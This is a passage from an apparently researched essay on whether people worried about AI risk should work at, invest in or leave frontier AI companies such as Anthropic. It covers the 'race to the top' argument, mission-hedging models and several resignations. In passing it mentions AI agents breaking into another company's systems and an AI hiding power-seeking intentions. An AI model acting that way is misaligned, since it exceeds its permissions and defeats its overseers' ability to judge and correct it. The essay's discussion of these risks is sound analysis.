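Amodei defends a more ambitious argument, which could justify capabilities jobs as well. He calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top": if one company shows that it can build AI responsibly, it raises the standard for the whole industry. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces a reply that Amodei wrote in October 2026 to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. In it Amodei says that the strategy works far better when the company is at the frontier. The argument needs five premises:

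1. Somebody will build extremely powerful AI soon, whether or not the careful company takes part.
2. How dangerous that is depends partly on which companies are in the lead.
3. This company is more careful than those that would lead without it, and will stay so under commercial pressure.
4. It must be at or near the frontier to study the most capable models, influence its rivals and be taken seriously by governments.
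5. The good it does there outweighs the extra speed and competition it causes.

If they are all true, the company should keep competing, and even its sales staff may be making the world safer. 80,000 Hours accepts that this is possible but stresses that the company must really be unusually responsible.

Amodei supports the third premise with a list of decisions that put Anthropic at a disadvantage. Anthropic had its powerful Mythos models in February 2026 but delayed their general release until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in hacking. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), he thinks the delay probably lost Anthropic a large part of a lead of several months. Anthropic also turned away Chinese-controlled companies and supported California's AI safety law, SB 53, when regulation was unpopular.

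Calvin had his own list, which included $500 billion in deals for computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and a remark from the company that "you can't do safety from second place." Amodei described the spending as ordinary business and agreed that Anthropic could have handled some of the other matters better. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic's sacrifices were real, but thinks it had to make several of them for other reasons.

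Both lists can be accurate, because the strategy calls for both racing and caution. Anthropic would face a harder test if caution threatened its place at the frontier, which the Mythos delay did not do. A lead also gives a company limited time to be careful. By October, Anthropic was saying that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws.

Being more careful than one's rivals may not be enough, either. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, judges a company by whether it would notice that its safety efforts were failing and stop enlarging its models until it understood them better. It concludes that every major company fails this test. Whether this defeats Amodei's argument depends on how hard the safety problem is. If a competent and conscientious company can solve it, it matters a great deal who leads,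 but if nobody can solve it in the time available, having the most careful company in the lead won't prevent the catastrophe.

### Speeding up the race

There is some evidence that a company at the frontier can influence its rivals. In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety conditions for developing more powerful models, and within about a year OpenAI and Google DeepMind had comparable policies. 80,000 Hours thinks Anthropic's example influenced them. In February 2026, however, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause even if its rivals did not. Amodei defends the change as necessary flexibility, but rivals could follow Anthropic in loosening their policies too. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development, and the faster race gives companies a reason to loosen them further.

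Anthropic also gives OpenAI and Google another strong competitor. Benton (2026) argues in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety. 80,000 Hours partly defends speed, arguing that if researchers slow down while the world's supply of computing power keeps growing, AI might later advance more suddenly and leave less time to adapt. That would be a reason for caution about any slowdown, but it doesn't support Anthropic in particular.

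The first premise is that somebody will build the technology anyway, but the company has some power to change that. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes this point in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). He isn't sure whether it can be right to build a technology that threatens everyone if you would do it more safely than your competitors, but he is sure that anyone who does so must also do everything in their power "to *change the circumstances*."

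A company cannot fairly cite the lack of rules as its reason to race if it also weakens the rules, and Anthropic's record on this is mixed. Amodei says the company argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than California passed. Calvin objects that a draft federal bill Anthropic shared with Congress would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it very hard for the government to block a dangerous system.

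### Lending the race respectability

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories say Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first", and uses its reputation for safety to attract investors, employees and the public. They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people had signed by November 24, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*.

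The Center charged that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI but presents it to investors as a core advantage, that it dropped its commitment to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken safety bills (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). The signatories range from AI safety researchers to people who want AI built as fast as possible, so they can't all be objecting that Anthropic endangers humanity. They all distrust a company that, in the words of the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good".

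Anthropic could be unsafe and still be safer than its rivals, so the statement doesn't refute the case for having a careful company in the lead. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. Even that could be true of the most careful company if it were also the first to build an AI it couldn't control.

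Ten days after the statement appeared, an Anthropic spokesperson said in the same article that the company wanted to prove that a careful AI company can also do well in business, and to get its rivals to compete on safety. This defense restates the strategy without answering the three charges, although Amodei had already defended the weaker pause policy in October.

The charge of lending respectability also applies to employees. A reader of the 2023 career review compared joining an AI company with joining the Manhattan Project after a physicist had calculated a 10% chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. The reader thought safety-minded people had already done a lot to make the big AI companies look responsible. 80,000 Hours replied that a careful AI project, unlike an oil company or a bomb programme, might substantially reduce the risk of human extinction.

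This objection applies more to safety staff than to anyone else at the company, because much of the company's reputation for safety rests on them. A respected safety researcher reassures the public, recruits and legislators, whereas a salesperson adds to revenue. Carlsmith knew that his move would suggest more approval of Anthropic than he felt, and he published his disagreements partly to correct that impression, which most employees don't do.

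He also accepted that he was adding to the already large share of AI safety workers that Anthropic employs. This concentration could narrow their range of views and make them less willing to criticise the company.

### When they would leave

Carlsmith says he would leave Anthropic if he came to think the job was a mistake. He would also have a strong reason to leave if the job stopped him from writing publicly as much as he wants. Anthropic agreed that he needs approval only for writing about his own work there, and can otherwise write freely if he makes clear that he speaks for himself. He thinks the most likely reason he would leave is that he could do more good elsewhere.

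He also thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race, even if no other company does, and turn to advocacy or to safety research that it gives away. He wishes he were more confident that it would. He doesn't name an event that would show that the time had come.

Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was speaking only for himself, told Rob Wiblin in an interview that he would want no part in continuing if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If its intentions were unclear, his answer would depend on what a pause could achieve. Stopping might persuade governments to act and other companies to follow, or they might dismiss it and carry on. The unclear case probably matters most, since an AI that wanted power would have reason to hide it.

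80,000 Hours advises employees to keep enough savings to live on for 6 to 12 months, keep friends whose incomes don't depend on the company, and watch for changes that turn a useful job into a harmful one. It has heard of companies encouraging applicants for safety jobs to try out for other roles instead.

These conditions leave a lot to the employee's judgement at the time. Hubinger puts extinction risk above 10% within a decade, says that Anthropic has no plan yet, and stays, so neither a high risk nor the lack of a plan is enough to make him leave. Before taking the job, someone who wanted a firmer limit could write down what evidence would make them resign and give a copy to a friend outside the company.

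## The case for investing in AI and giving the gains away

Someone who owns shares in an AI company but doesn't work there can't claim to be making its models safer, so investors who fear AI usually defend their investment by pointing to what the profits will pay for.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to AI safety, invested in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. He describes his policy as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He gives three reasons. First, prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, so he thinks Anthropic would have started anyway, probably with venture capital. Second, the amount he gives away rises and falls with his wealth. Third, AI safety needs his money most if AI advances quickly, which is also when AI companies are likely to be worth most.

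Only the claim about fundraising bears on whether the investment does harm. If Anthropic would have raised the same money elsewhere, almost any good that Tallinn's giving does is a net gain. Otherwise he has to weigh that good against whatever he helped Anthropic do. He thinks that early backing from investors who shared the founders' concerns may have helped the company recruit, though he isn't sure. He also believes the founders didn't want venture capitalists' interest in profit to have much influence on their early strategy. If he is right about that, he offered them something that other investors did not, which slightly weakens his claim that someone else would have invested in his place.

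Tallinn hesitated to invest in Anthropic because it would look like approval of the company. Wei Dai, a writer on AI risk, declined an opportunity to invest partly for the same reason. A world in which Tallinn had also refused doesn't seem obviously better to him.

The weak point of Tallinn's policy is timing. Shares in a private company are hard to turn into cash, and before Anthropic went public, Tallinn said that this greatly limited his giving and that his policy doesn't work well if dangerous AI arrives very soon. Grants listed by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes much of his money, grew from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024, and about half of his giving doesn't appear there. These are large sums for AI safety, but money tied up in shares can't fund research that is needed before he can sell them.

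### Mission hedging

Tallinn's point about fast progress is an example of mission hedging, which means holding assets that gain value when the problem a donor wants to solve gets worse. The economist Brigitte Roth Tran introduced the idea for charitable foundations. She argued that a foundation that fights climate change might hold more oil shares than an ordinary investor would, because oil companies prosper when the foundation most needs money. Hauke Hillebrandt, a researcher in the effective altruism movement, which looks for the most effective ways of doing good, extended her idea to tobacco, factory farming and AI.

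Hillebrandt illustrates it with a climate foundation that has $1 million to invest. Ordinary investments earn $50,000 whatever happens. Oil shares earn $10,000 if the world warms by 1°C and $60,000 if it warms by 4°C, and the two futures are equally likely. In the cooler future, $1,000 buys 10 years of healthy life. In the hotter one it buys 100, because there is more harm to prevent. The expected number of healthy years is then

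$$\text{Oil shares: } 0.5 \times (10 \times 10) + 0.5 \times (60 \times 100) = 3{,}050$$

$$\text{Ordinary investments: } 0.5 \times (50 \times 10) + 0.5 \times (50 \times 100) = 2{,}750$$

The foundation earns $15,000 less on average from oil but does more good with it.

This works only if buying the shares doesn't make the problem worse. Hillebrandt thinks this condition roughly holds in the stock market, where another buyer will usually take any shares that a worried investor refuses. He warns that it may not hold for early funding of a new company, which might otherwise never get started. By his standard, buying Alphabet shares is a fairly safe way to hedge against AI, but joining Anthropic's first funding round was much riskier, unless Tallinn is right that other investors would have funded the company.

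The strategy also works only if the shares rise as the danger grows. An AI company's shares could instead fall if there were a frightening accident or a strict new law, or if a rival overtook it. Hillebrandt recommends spreading the money over several companies, which helps if one of them falls behind but not if a scandal lowers share prices across the industry. He also thinks mission hedging suits AI best when progress is gradual, because the donor needs time to sell the shares and spend the money.

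### What a dollar can do in a boom

Unlike a selfish investor, a donor should consider the futures in which everyone dies, because the donor hopes to spend the money before the catastrophe to help prevent it.

Take the same two investments as before, with even odds of a boom: AI shares triple in a boom and halve otherwise, while the fund returns 1.5 times the money either way. Suppose a donated dollar does 3 units of good in a boom, when the danger is greater, and 1 unit otherwise. For each dollar invested, the expected good is

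$$\text{AI shares: } 0.5 \times 3 \times 3 + 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 1 = 4.75$$

$$\text{Fund: } 0.5 \times 1.5 \times 3 + 0.5 \times 1.5 \times 1 = 3$$

AI shares win easily. But suppose a dollar does only half a unit of good in a boom, because other donors have become rich too or because the money comes too late:

$$\text{AI shares: } 0.5 \times 3 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 1 = 1.0$$

$$\text{Fund: } 0.5 \times 1.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 1.5 \times 1 = 1.125$$

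Now the fund is better, even though AI shares still make more money on average. The two would be equally good if a dollar did two thirds as much good in a boom as it does otherwise.

AI shares have a head start here because their expected return is 1.75, compared with 1.5 for the fund. The essay *When to diversify?*, published soon after the crypto exchange FTX collapsed, shows how to separate this head start from the hedge itself. If $R$ is the return on the investment and $I$ is the good that each dollar does when the donor gives it away, then

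$$E[R \times I] = E[R] \times E[I] + \text{Cov}(R, I)$$

The covariance, $\text{Cov}(R, I)$, measures how much the investment tends to return more when money does more good. If a dollar does 3 units of good in a boom, the average return multiplied by the average good per dollar is 3.5, and the covariance adds 1.25. If it does half a unit, the covariance subtracts about 0.31. An investor who wants AI shares only because they expect the shares to beat the market is trying to make money, not mission hedging.

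The main dispute is whether a donated dollar would do more good in a boom. One reason it might is that a good research idea matters more when time is short. If dangerous AI is decades away, somebody else will probably have the same idea in time, so funding it now makes less difference.

However, money can't always speed up research, and governments may start paying for safety once the danger is obvious. People who think safety research can succeed only if AI slows down should arguably do the opposite of mission hedging and hold assets that would do well in an AI crash. A crash might give researchers extra years, but it would also shrink the fortunes of donors who own AI shares. People who had warned about AI might also look like alarmists just when they needed new funders.

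Supporters of AI shares can reply that the gains may be large enough to make up for money being less useful in a boom. If AI companies grew from a twentieth of the stock market's value to half of it, their shares would do ten times as well as the market as a whole, so money would have to become much less useful to cancel out the gain. This is a strong argument if the boom lasts for years. But if most of the gain came in the last few months before a catastrophe, donors would have little time to spend it, and some might keep waiting for the price to rise further.

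### Michael Dickens's test

In 2022, Michael Dickens, who researches how charitable donors should invest, built a model to test whether donors concerned about AI should hedge in this way. He compared AI shares with a diversified portfolio bought partly with borrowed money. Borrowing to invest, known as leverage, multiplies both gains and losses.

Leverage matters because the diversified portfolio is much steadier. Dickens assumed that AI shares would return 7% a year with a volatility (how widely returns vary from year to year) of 25%, and that a mix of the world's shares and bonds would return 5% with a volatility of 9%. If borrowing costs 2% a year, a donor could borrow to hold about 2.8 times their own money in this mix, take the same risk as with AI shares, and expect to earn about 10% a year.

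AI shares could still be the better investment if they did very well in the futures where money was most useful. In Dickens's main model, the value of an extra dollar rises in proportion to AI progress, so the case for AI shares depends on how unpredictable that progress is and how closely the shares follow it.

He estimated the volatility, or unpredictability, of AI progress at 18% to 20% based on revenue swings in other industries, about 15% based on AI models' scores on standard tests, and 4% to 9% based on forecasts of when AGI would arrive. He measured the link between shares and AI progress by their correlation, which is 1 if two things always move together in proportion and 0 if there is no such link. A simple basket of technology shares had a correlation of perhaps 0.2 with AI progress, and he doubted that any investment could do better than 0.5.

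| Volatility of AI progress | Correlation at which AI shares beat the leveraged world portfolio |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 or more |
| 15% | 0.3 or more |
| 10% | 0.5 or more |
| Less than 10% | No plausible correlation is high enough |

AI shares therefore needed a better correlation with AI progress than a simple basket could offer, even when progress was very unpredictable. They did even worse when compared with a portfolio of shares chosen for features that Dickens expected to bring higher returns. In another version of the model, where donors' wealth grows until transformative AI arrives, he found no reasonable assumptions under which mission hedging won. He estimated a 70% chance that AI safety donors should not move more money into mission hedging.

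Dickens was judging where the next dollar should go, given what donors already owned. In a related model, he found that an ideal charitable portfolio might eventually put 5% to 20% into investments chosen for this kind of correlation, after allowing for risk. He also thought that donors who can't borrow should probably hedge a little, because leverage is what makes the alternative attractive.

Dickens acknowledges that the weakest part of his model is its assumption about how useful money would be as AI advances, which he more or less made up. Some of his data is also out of date. In 2022, the companies doing the most AI research were giants such as Google, whose share prices depended mainly on things other than AI. Anthropic's value depends almost entirely on AI, so its shares may follow AI progress more closely than anything Dickens could measure, though owning a single company is also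 riskier.

Dickens's result also doesn't show that Tallinn chose badly in 2021. Tallinn bought into a start-up that the stock market valued at $1.5 trillion five years later, whereas Dickens assumed that AI shares would earn no more than the average American company. If AI shares beat the market by one percentage point a year, they would be a better choice in his model than the leveraged world portfolio, even if they were only weakly linked to AI progress. But anyone who could reliably pick shares that beat the market would have a good reason to buy them, whether or not they feared AI.

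### What happened to a leveraged AI fund

Borrowing to invest looks safer in a model than it was for Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher famous for an essay predicting rapid AI progress. His hedge fund, Situational Awareness, grew to $45 billion by betting on companies that supply AI developers with chips and data centres. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* that the fund borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of its own.

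In July 2026, chip shares fell sharply and the fund's lenders demanded more security for their loans. To raise cash, Aschenbrenner had to sell most of his publicly traded shares to the investment firm Citadel at more than 10% below the market price. He also tried to sell $3.5 billion of the fund's stake in Anthropic, then still private, but the deal fell through. The fund lost 67% that month and removed all its leverage, according to Sen and Saini (2026) of Reuters.

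Even after this, the fund was up 88.5% for the year at the end of September, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* (2026). It had lost 65% in the previous three months, which implies that its investors' money had grown to more than five times its January value by the end of June. Someone who cashed out then and donated the proceeds could have given away nearly three times as much as someone who waited until the end of September. These figures don't include October, when AI shares fell again.

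Situational Awareness is a commercial fund, and its bets were far more concentrated than the portfolio Dickens had in mind. Investors who joined in January did fine, but a charity that relied on the fund to pay researchers' salaries would have been in serious trouble over the summer. Tallinn's worry about illiquid shares proved justified even for an investor as well connected as Aschenbrenner.

### The money at Anthropic

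Far more money now depends on this argument than when Tallinn and Hillebrandt made it. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three sources of charitable money at Anthropic, all in the company's shares.

| Source | Approximate value | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion at $87.64 a share | The company has given the fund 5% of its shares, but has set no timetable for distributing the money |
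| Employees' pledges and the company's match | $23 billion pledged and $53 billion in matching shares, at $95 a share | About half of the staff take part |
| Co-founders' pledges | $112 billion at $83 a share | The seven founders intend to give away 80% of their equity, but can change their minds |

Anthropic's matching scheme matters most to someone deciding whether to work there. The company adds three shares for each share a longer-serving employee pledges, and one for each share a newer employee pledges. A longer-serving employee who pledges $1 million of equity therefore sends $4 million to charity. This makes Anthropic an unusually good place for earning to give, which means taking well-paid work or investing in order to donate the proceeds.

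Anthropic's other shareholders bear the cost of the match. Weinberg reports in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the company showed prospective investors a large non-cash expense for its giving. But most of those shareholders presumably wouldn't have given the money to charity, so for a donor, nearly all of the match is extra money for charity.

Hardly any of this wealth can fund safety research yet. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). The founders may have to wait until November, although they may be able to sell some shares earlier. Even then, donors can put shares into a donor-advised fund, a charitable account with no deadline for passing the money on. For someone who shares Hubinger's fear that AI could kill everyone within a decade,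 a delay of several years could make the money much less useful.

The founders' large pledges are also not binding. Anthropic describes them in its filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders haven't settled who will receive the money or when. An employee who defends a capabilities job by promising to donate should probably count only the equity they can no longer take back.

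Much of the money may also go to other causes. Pollard reports that charities in fields from global health to animal welfare hope for a share, and the philosopher Peter Singer called the money a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity to reduce extreme poverty. Anthropic's recent gifts include $50 million for nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area, with a food bank and a toy programme among the first recipients. These may be excellent uses of money, but they don't reduce extinction risk, so they don't fit Tallinn's argument.

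Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, was one of Anthropic's earliest investors and is the biggest funder of nonprofits working on AI safety. According to a New York Times article excerpted in Jacobine (2026), *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, he and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their Anthropic shares, now worth billions of dollars, into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not personally profit from selling them. Moskovitz said they had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down.

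Moskovitz and Tuna transferred the shares, so they can't take back the gains as they could with a revocable pledge. But Moskovitz says the investment has not achieved what they wanted, because Anthropic is racing. The best remaining defence of the investment is Tallinn's argument that Anthropic would have found the money anyway, and that some of the profit can now go to charity.

### When donors all own the same shares

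A donor choosing investments should consider what other donors own. If everyone who pays for AI safety holds Anthropic shares, their wealth will rise and fall together. When the shares do well, donors will compete to fund the same researchers, and each extra dollar will do less. When the shares do badly, researchers will lose several funders at once.

*When to diversify?* treats this as the main lesson of mission hedging for most donors. In one example, effective altruists hold 30% of the money they intend to give away in a single risky asset. Another donor who buys the same asset will have the most to give when everyone else does too, so the covariance is negative. In a separate example, someone who gives only to reduce AI risk might reasonably hold 20% of their portfolio in AI shares. But according to the essay, the harm from copying other donors would probably outweigh the benefit of hedging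 in most cases. It cites the collapse of FTX, after which the charities that relied on its founder's fortune lost their funding almost overnight.

Anthropic makes the problem much worse. Between November 19 and 23, 2026, its share price fell from about $95 to $87.64, reducing the estimated value of the company's fund, its employees' pledges and the match by $12 billion, about 290 times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund listed in grants for 2024. Few donors outside Anthropic are rich enough to make up for a large fall in its shares, but they can at least avoid the same loss themselves.

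Some people who advise these donors have therefore argued that the donors should sell much of their Anthropic stock once they can. Their main reason is the one Dickens gave, that a leveraged mix of other investments should earn more for the same risk. Not all of them agree about the leverage, which is understandable after Aschenbrenner's experience in July. They worry less about the donors having so much money in one company, but I think that is the stronger reason to sell, because it doesn't require anyone to borrow or to beat the market.

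Anthropic's success could also change how much a donated dollar achieves. If the company led the industry, it might give outside safety researchers better access to its models, which would help donations to those researchers achieve more. It might also do the easier safety research itself and leave donors to fund work on harder problems. Nobody has a good estimate of either effect, so neither is much of a reason to keep the shares.

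### Whether a donation can make up for the danger

Many people would object that giving money away doesn't give anyone the right to endanger other people's lives. Someone who helps build a dangerous technology and then donates the profits may be attempting moral offsetting, trying to make a harmful act permissible by doing at least as much good elsewhere. An investor whose money adds nothing to the risk has no harm to offset, though some people would still call the investment wrong. The objection matters more for founders, early investors, and employees who take jobs advancing AI capabilities so that they can donate their earnings.

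Carbon offsets are the familiar example. If a traveller's flight emits a tonne of carbon dioxide and the traveller pays someone to remove a tonne straight away, the climate is no worse and nobody has much to complain about. It would be very different if the traveller ran over a pedestrian and then gave enough to charity to save two strangers, because the gift, though admirable, would do nothing for the pedestrian.

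The philosophers Christian Barry and Garrett Cullity argue that it is sometimes, but not always, permissible to pair an act that is too risky on its own with another act that reduces risk by the same amount. For AI, a lot depends on whether the donation protects the same people the work endangers.

Suppose an employee's work raises the risk of extinction by one in a million, which means 8,000 expected deaths, and the employee gives $4 million to a charity that saves a life for every $5,000. The gift saves 800 people. Even if it saved 8,000, nearly everyone else on Earth would be in slightly more danger and get nothing in return.

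A gift to AI safety does better by this standard. Extinction would kill everyone, so a donation that makes it less likely protects everyone the employee's work endangers. If the donation lowers the risk by more than one in a million, each of them is safer on balance. Few employees in other harmful industries can match the people they protect so closely to the people they put at risk.

It is much harder to tell whether the donation offsets the risk. Suppose that $10 billion of spending on AI safety would lower extinction risk by one percentage point. At that rate, $4 million lowers it by four in a million, which easily outweighs the harm. If the same reduction took $100 billion, $4 million would lower the risk by only 0.4 in a million, and the employee would have left everyone worse off. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, and each extra dollar would probably reduce the risk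 by less as donors spent more.

Nobody can measure a millionth of extinction risk the way engineers can measure a tonne of carbon. Some safety research also speeds up AI, and Tallinn acknowledges that people advising on his grants often disagree about whether a project would help or do harm. The employee adds to the danger now, but the donation may come years later, from shares that could fall in the meantime. To be fairly sure of doing more good than harm, an employee would have to aim well above the break-even point, and should give early rather than wait for a higher share price.

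Even a donation that cancelled the risk exactly would not satisfy everyone. Suppose the employee's work makes one kind of AI disaster slightly more likely, and the donation makes another kind less likely by the same amount. Before any disaster happens, everyone has the same chance of survival as if the employee had done neither. But if the first disaster happens, the employee has helped to cause it, and its victims never agreed to the exchange. A consequentialist would see nothing wrong with the exchange because it adds no expected harm, but a deontologist might say that the employee had no right to make it on other people's behalf.

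I find the deontologist's complaint much less persuasive when the donation clearly lowers the risk for everyone, because almost anyone would accept that exchange if asked. The complaint is stronger when the benefit is doubtful, as it usually is, and when the person who judges the exchange fair also keeps part of the money. Donors may also become less careful about harm after giving, which psychologists call moral licensing.

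A donation also helps make up for the harm only if the person would not have made it otherwise. Moskovitz was already a billionaire before Anthropic existed and could have paid for AI safety research without owning any of the company, so only the extra giving that his Anthropic shares make possible can help offset any harm the investment did. An engineer who has no savings and could give almost nothing without the job can count nearly all of their donations.

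## The case for abstaining

Some people who fear AI have resigned from companies that build it or turned down a chance to own part of one. Their reasons differ, and a good reason for leaving one job may not justify leaving another.

Yoshua Bengio made the best-known appeal to abstain on October 8, 2026, in a letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work (Bengio, 2026, *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'*). He argues that safety work inside the companies isn't doing enough to slow a dangerous race, because it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to release. He rejects the argument that America must beat China, or that one American company must beat another, because he thinks neither country and none of the companies is ready to safely build the AI they are racing to build. He also doesn't expect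 governments to regulate it in time.

Bengio also offered an alternative place to work. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit trying to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it when he wrote that LawZero and groups like it lacked time and people.

He didn't condemn those who stay, and he granted that they have "real reasons", above all access to far more information and resources than outsiders have. He also admitted that he had once believed what he needed to believe to keep doing the work he loved.

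Safety researchers could reply that slowing the race was never their job. If they make a model less likely to deceive people, the world is safer even if the release date doesn't change. Bengio's complaint applies better to a company that won't release a model until it behaves well, because a good safety team then lets the company release it sooner. Whether the team does harm depends on whether the company would have waited without it.

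A safer design from LawZero may be useless if it arrives two years after the companies build superintelligence. Bengio's plan therefore needs either a slower race or companies willing to adopt LawZero's ideas. His letter also appeals most to the researchers who care most about safety, so if it persuades them to leave, the companies will keep researchers who are less concerned about it.

### Work that only outsiders can do

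Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems. Part of the job is to show that outsiders can check what AI companies are doing, and nobody on Anthropic's payroll can show that.

He thinks that holding AI progress at its present pace could be a win, and that engineers could build the tools to do it. But legal cover and political will are missing. Companies that agreed to restrain themselves together might break competition law, and he doesn't expect political will to appear while the public can't see what the companies are building. A company could lose control of its systems without anyone outside knowing. He wants companies to disclose how fast their models are improving, report accidents and near misses, and let independent assessors check whether they follow adequate safety rules.

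None of this implies that Benton's old job did harm. He could accept everything Carlsmith says about useful work inside a harmful company and still think he would be more useful at METR. Benton's argument also gives some insiders a reason to stay, because outside assessors need people in the company who will give them access and tell them where to look.

### Coxon and the race

Coxon objected to the work itself. He worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, so he was directly helping to make AI more powerful. In his resignation post, reproduced in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026), he accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of racing towards AI that improves itself. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed what was at stake, and that people at Anthropic had, but believed they had to get there first because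 nobody else would act responsibly.

Coxon thinks they need much better evidence for that belief. He wrote that trying to solve AI safety at top speed "should require extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available." He sees at least one alternative, which is for American companies to agree on a slower pace. He thought this had become more likely after AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Preventing a worldwide race might take measures that require greater sacrifices, such as a temporary ban on making models more capable.

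Coxon's former colleagues dispute little of this. Nolan reports that Marks, who stayed at Anthropic, also said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Marks added that researchers have no reliable way to align AI systems, only methods that nudge them towards better behaviour. He and Coxon seem to disagree mainly about what someone who knows this should do.

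Coxon's post drew a surge of public attention to AI risk, according to *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). He asked researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or use the moment to call for different conditions, rather than telling them all to resign. Researchers can call for different conditions without leaving, at least until their company objects.

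### How Zarkesh changed his mind

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on training AI to use computers, and later led a team that built tools for the company's researchers. He quit in about August 2026, partly because he no longer felt confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) still calls the company's founding premise sincere. He credits the company with valuable safety research, work with politicians on regulation, and real sacrifices, such as its recent decisions to delay training its next model and move a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety.

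He worries that if you believe your company is more likely than its rivals to do good, you have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes each compromise that keeps it ahead easier to justify. By his account, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then planned to stay near the frontier without pushing it forward, and eventually came to see progress towards self-improving AI as desirable.

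Zarkesh thinks Anthropic has sped up the AI race considerably by advancing the frontier itself and putting pressure on OpenAI and Google. He believes it has also helped China through distillation, in which developers train a model on the answers of a stronger one. He worries even more about Anthropic's distrust of its rivals, which he says has held back cooperation within the United States and with China. The company justifies racing by saying that others can't be trusted to lead, so it has a reason to keep distrusting them.

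Zarkesh gives the example of OpenAI, which recently published figures on how well its models predict text. These could help companies agree on a common limit, and he considers publishing them an act of good faith. He concedes that OpenAI may also expect such a limit to suit it commercially, and that the measure is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. He fears that Anthropic will find a reasonable objection to every proposal and won't be able to tell whether it is objecting for safety or competitive reasons.

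Zarkesh had hundreds of conversations in the three months after he left Anthropic, but no one can observe a world without the company. His account of how its strategy drifted is better evidence than his judgment of its total effect. That judgment matters most for jobs like his old one, which support everything the company does. He still doesn't want Anthropic to close. He thinks it is in an extraordinary position to do good if it can learn to question its view of its competitors.

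### Why Wei Dai turned down the shares

Wei Dai declined a chance to invest in Anthropic when it was still private. He mainly didn't want to signal approval of the company's plans and its views on safety, or to get personally involved in something he thought raised the risk of catastrophe. He also wanted to avoid a conflict of interest, since owning the shares might have biased what he thought and said about Anthropic.

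Some of these reasons are weaker now. Someone who buys a few Anthropic shares on the stock market today gives the company no money and signals almost nothing, unlike an early investor, whose name might reassure recruits. Owning the shares could still bias their judgment, and that risk presumably grows with the size of the holding.

Someone later asked Dai whether he regretted the decision, given that he could have done a lot of good with 350 times the money. He said he didn't, partly because he finds it hard to identify people or projects he can be confident won't do more harm than good. He said well-meaning people often make things worse, and gave Anthropic as an example. He had often regretted his own past attempts to direct resources to others, and thought their overall effect was unclear or even negative.

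He also trusts few people's strategies. When the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was trying to build safe AI itself, he thought it should be campaigning for a pause. Now that it does, he worries that it focuses too much on AI escaping human control and neglects other dangers. If controlling AI turned out to be easier than the institute expects, its warnings could cause a backlash.

This is a direct challenge to Tallinn's policy of investing in AI and giving the proceeds to AI safety. A return of 350 times the investment is worth having only if each dollar does some good:

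$$350 \times 0 = 0$$

If a donated dollar does slight harm on average, giving away a bigger fortune does more harm. Dai thinks the giving would have to be clearly beneficial before it could justify the investment.

Dai's answer is less convincing as a general case against earning to give. A donor who has lost hope in AI safety projects could pay for malaria nets, whose benefits are much easier to measure. That wouldn't make up for any increase in extinction risk, but it would be a good use of money if the investment added nothing to the risk. Dai would still have had other reasons to refuse.

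### Gambling with other people's lives

Another objection to building frontier AI would apply even if Anthropic were doing more good than harm. Each of us has a right not to be killed, and arguably a right not to have strangers put our lives at risk without our consent. Someone who points a revolver with one loaded chamber at a sleeping man and pulls the trigger wrongs him even if the gun doesn't fire. On this view, people who build frontier AI do something similar to eight billion others, hardly any of whom have agreed to it.

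Building AI for money seems harder to justify. A company's staff and shareholders would die with everyone else if the gamble failed, but they gain far more than most people if it succeeds, and the company's leaders decide whether the odds are good enough.

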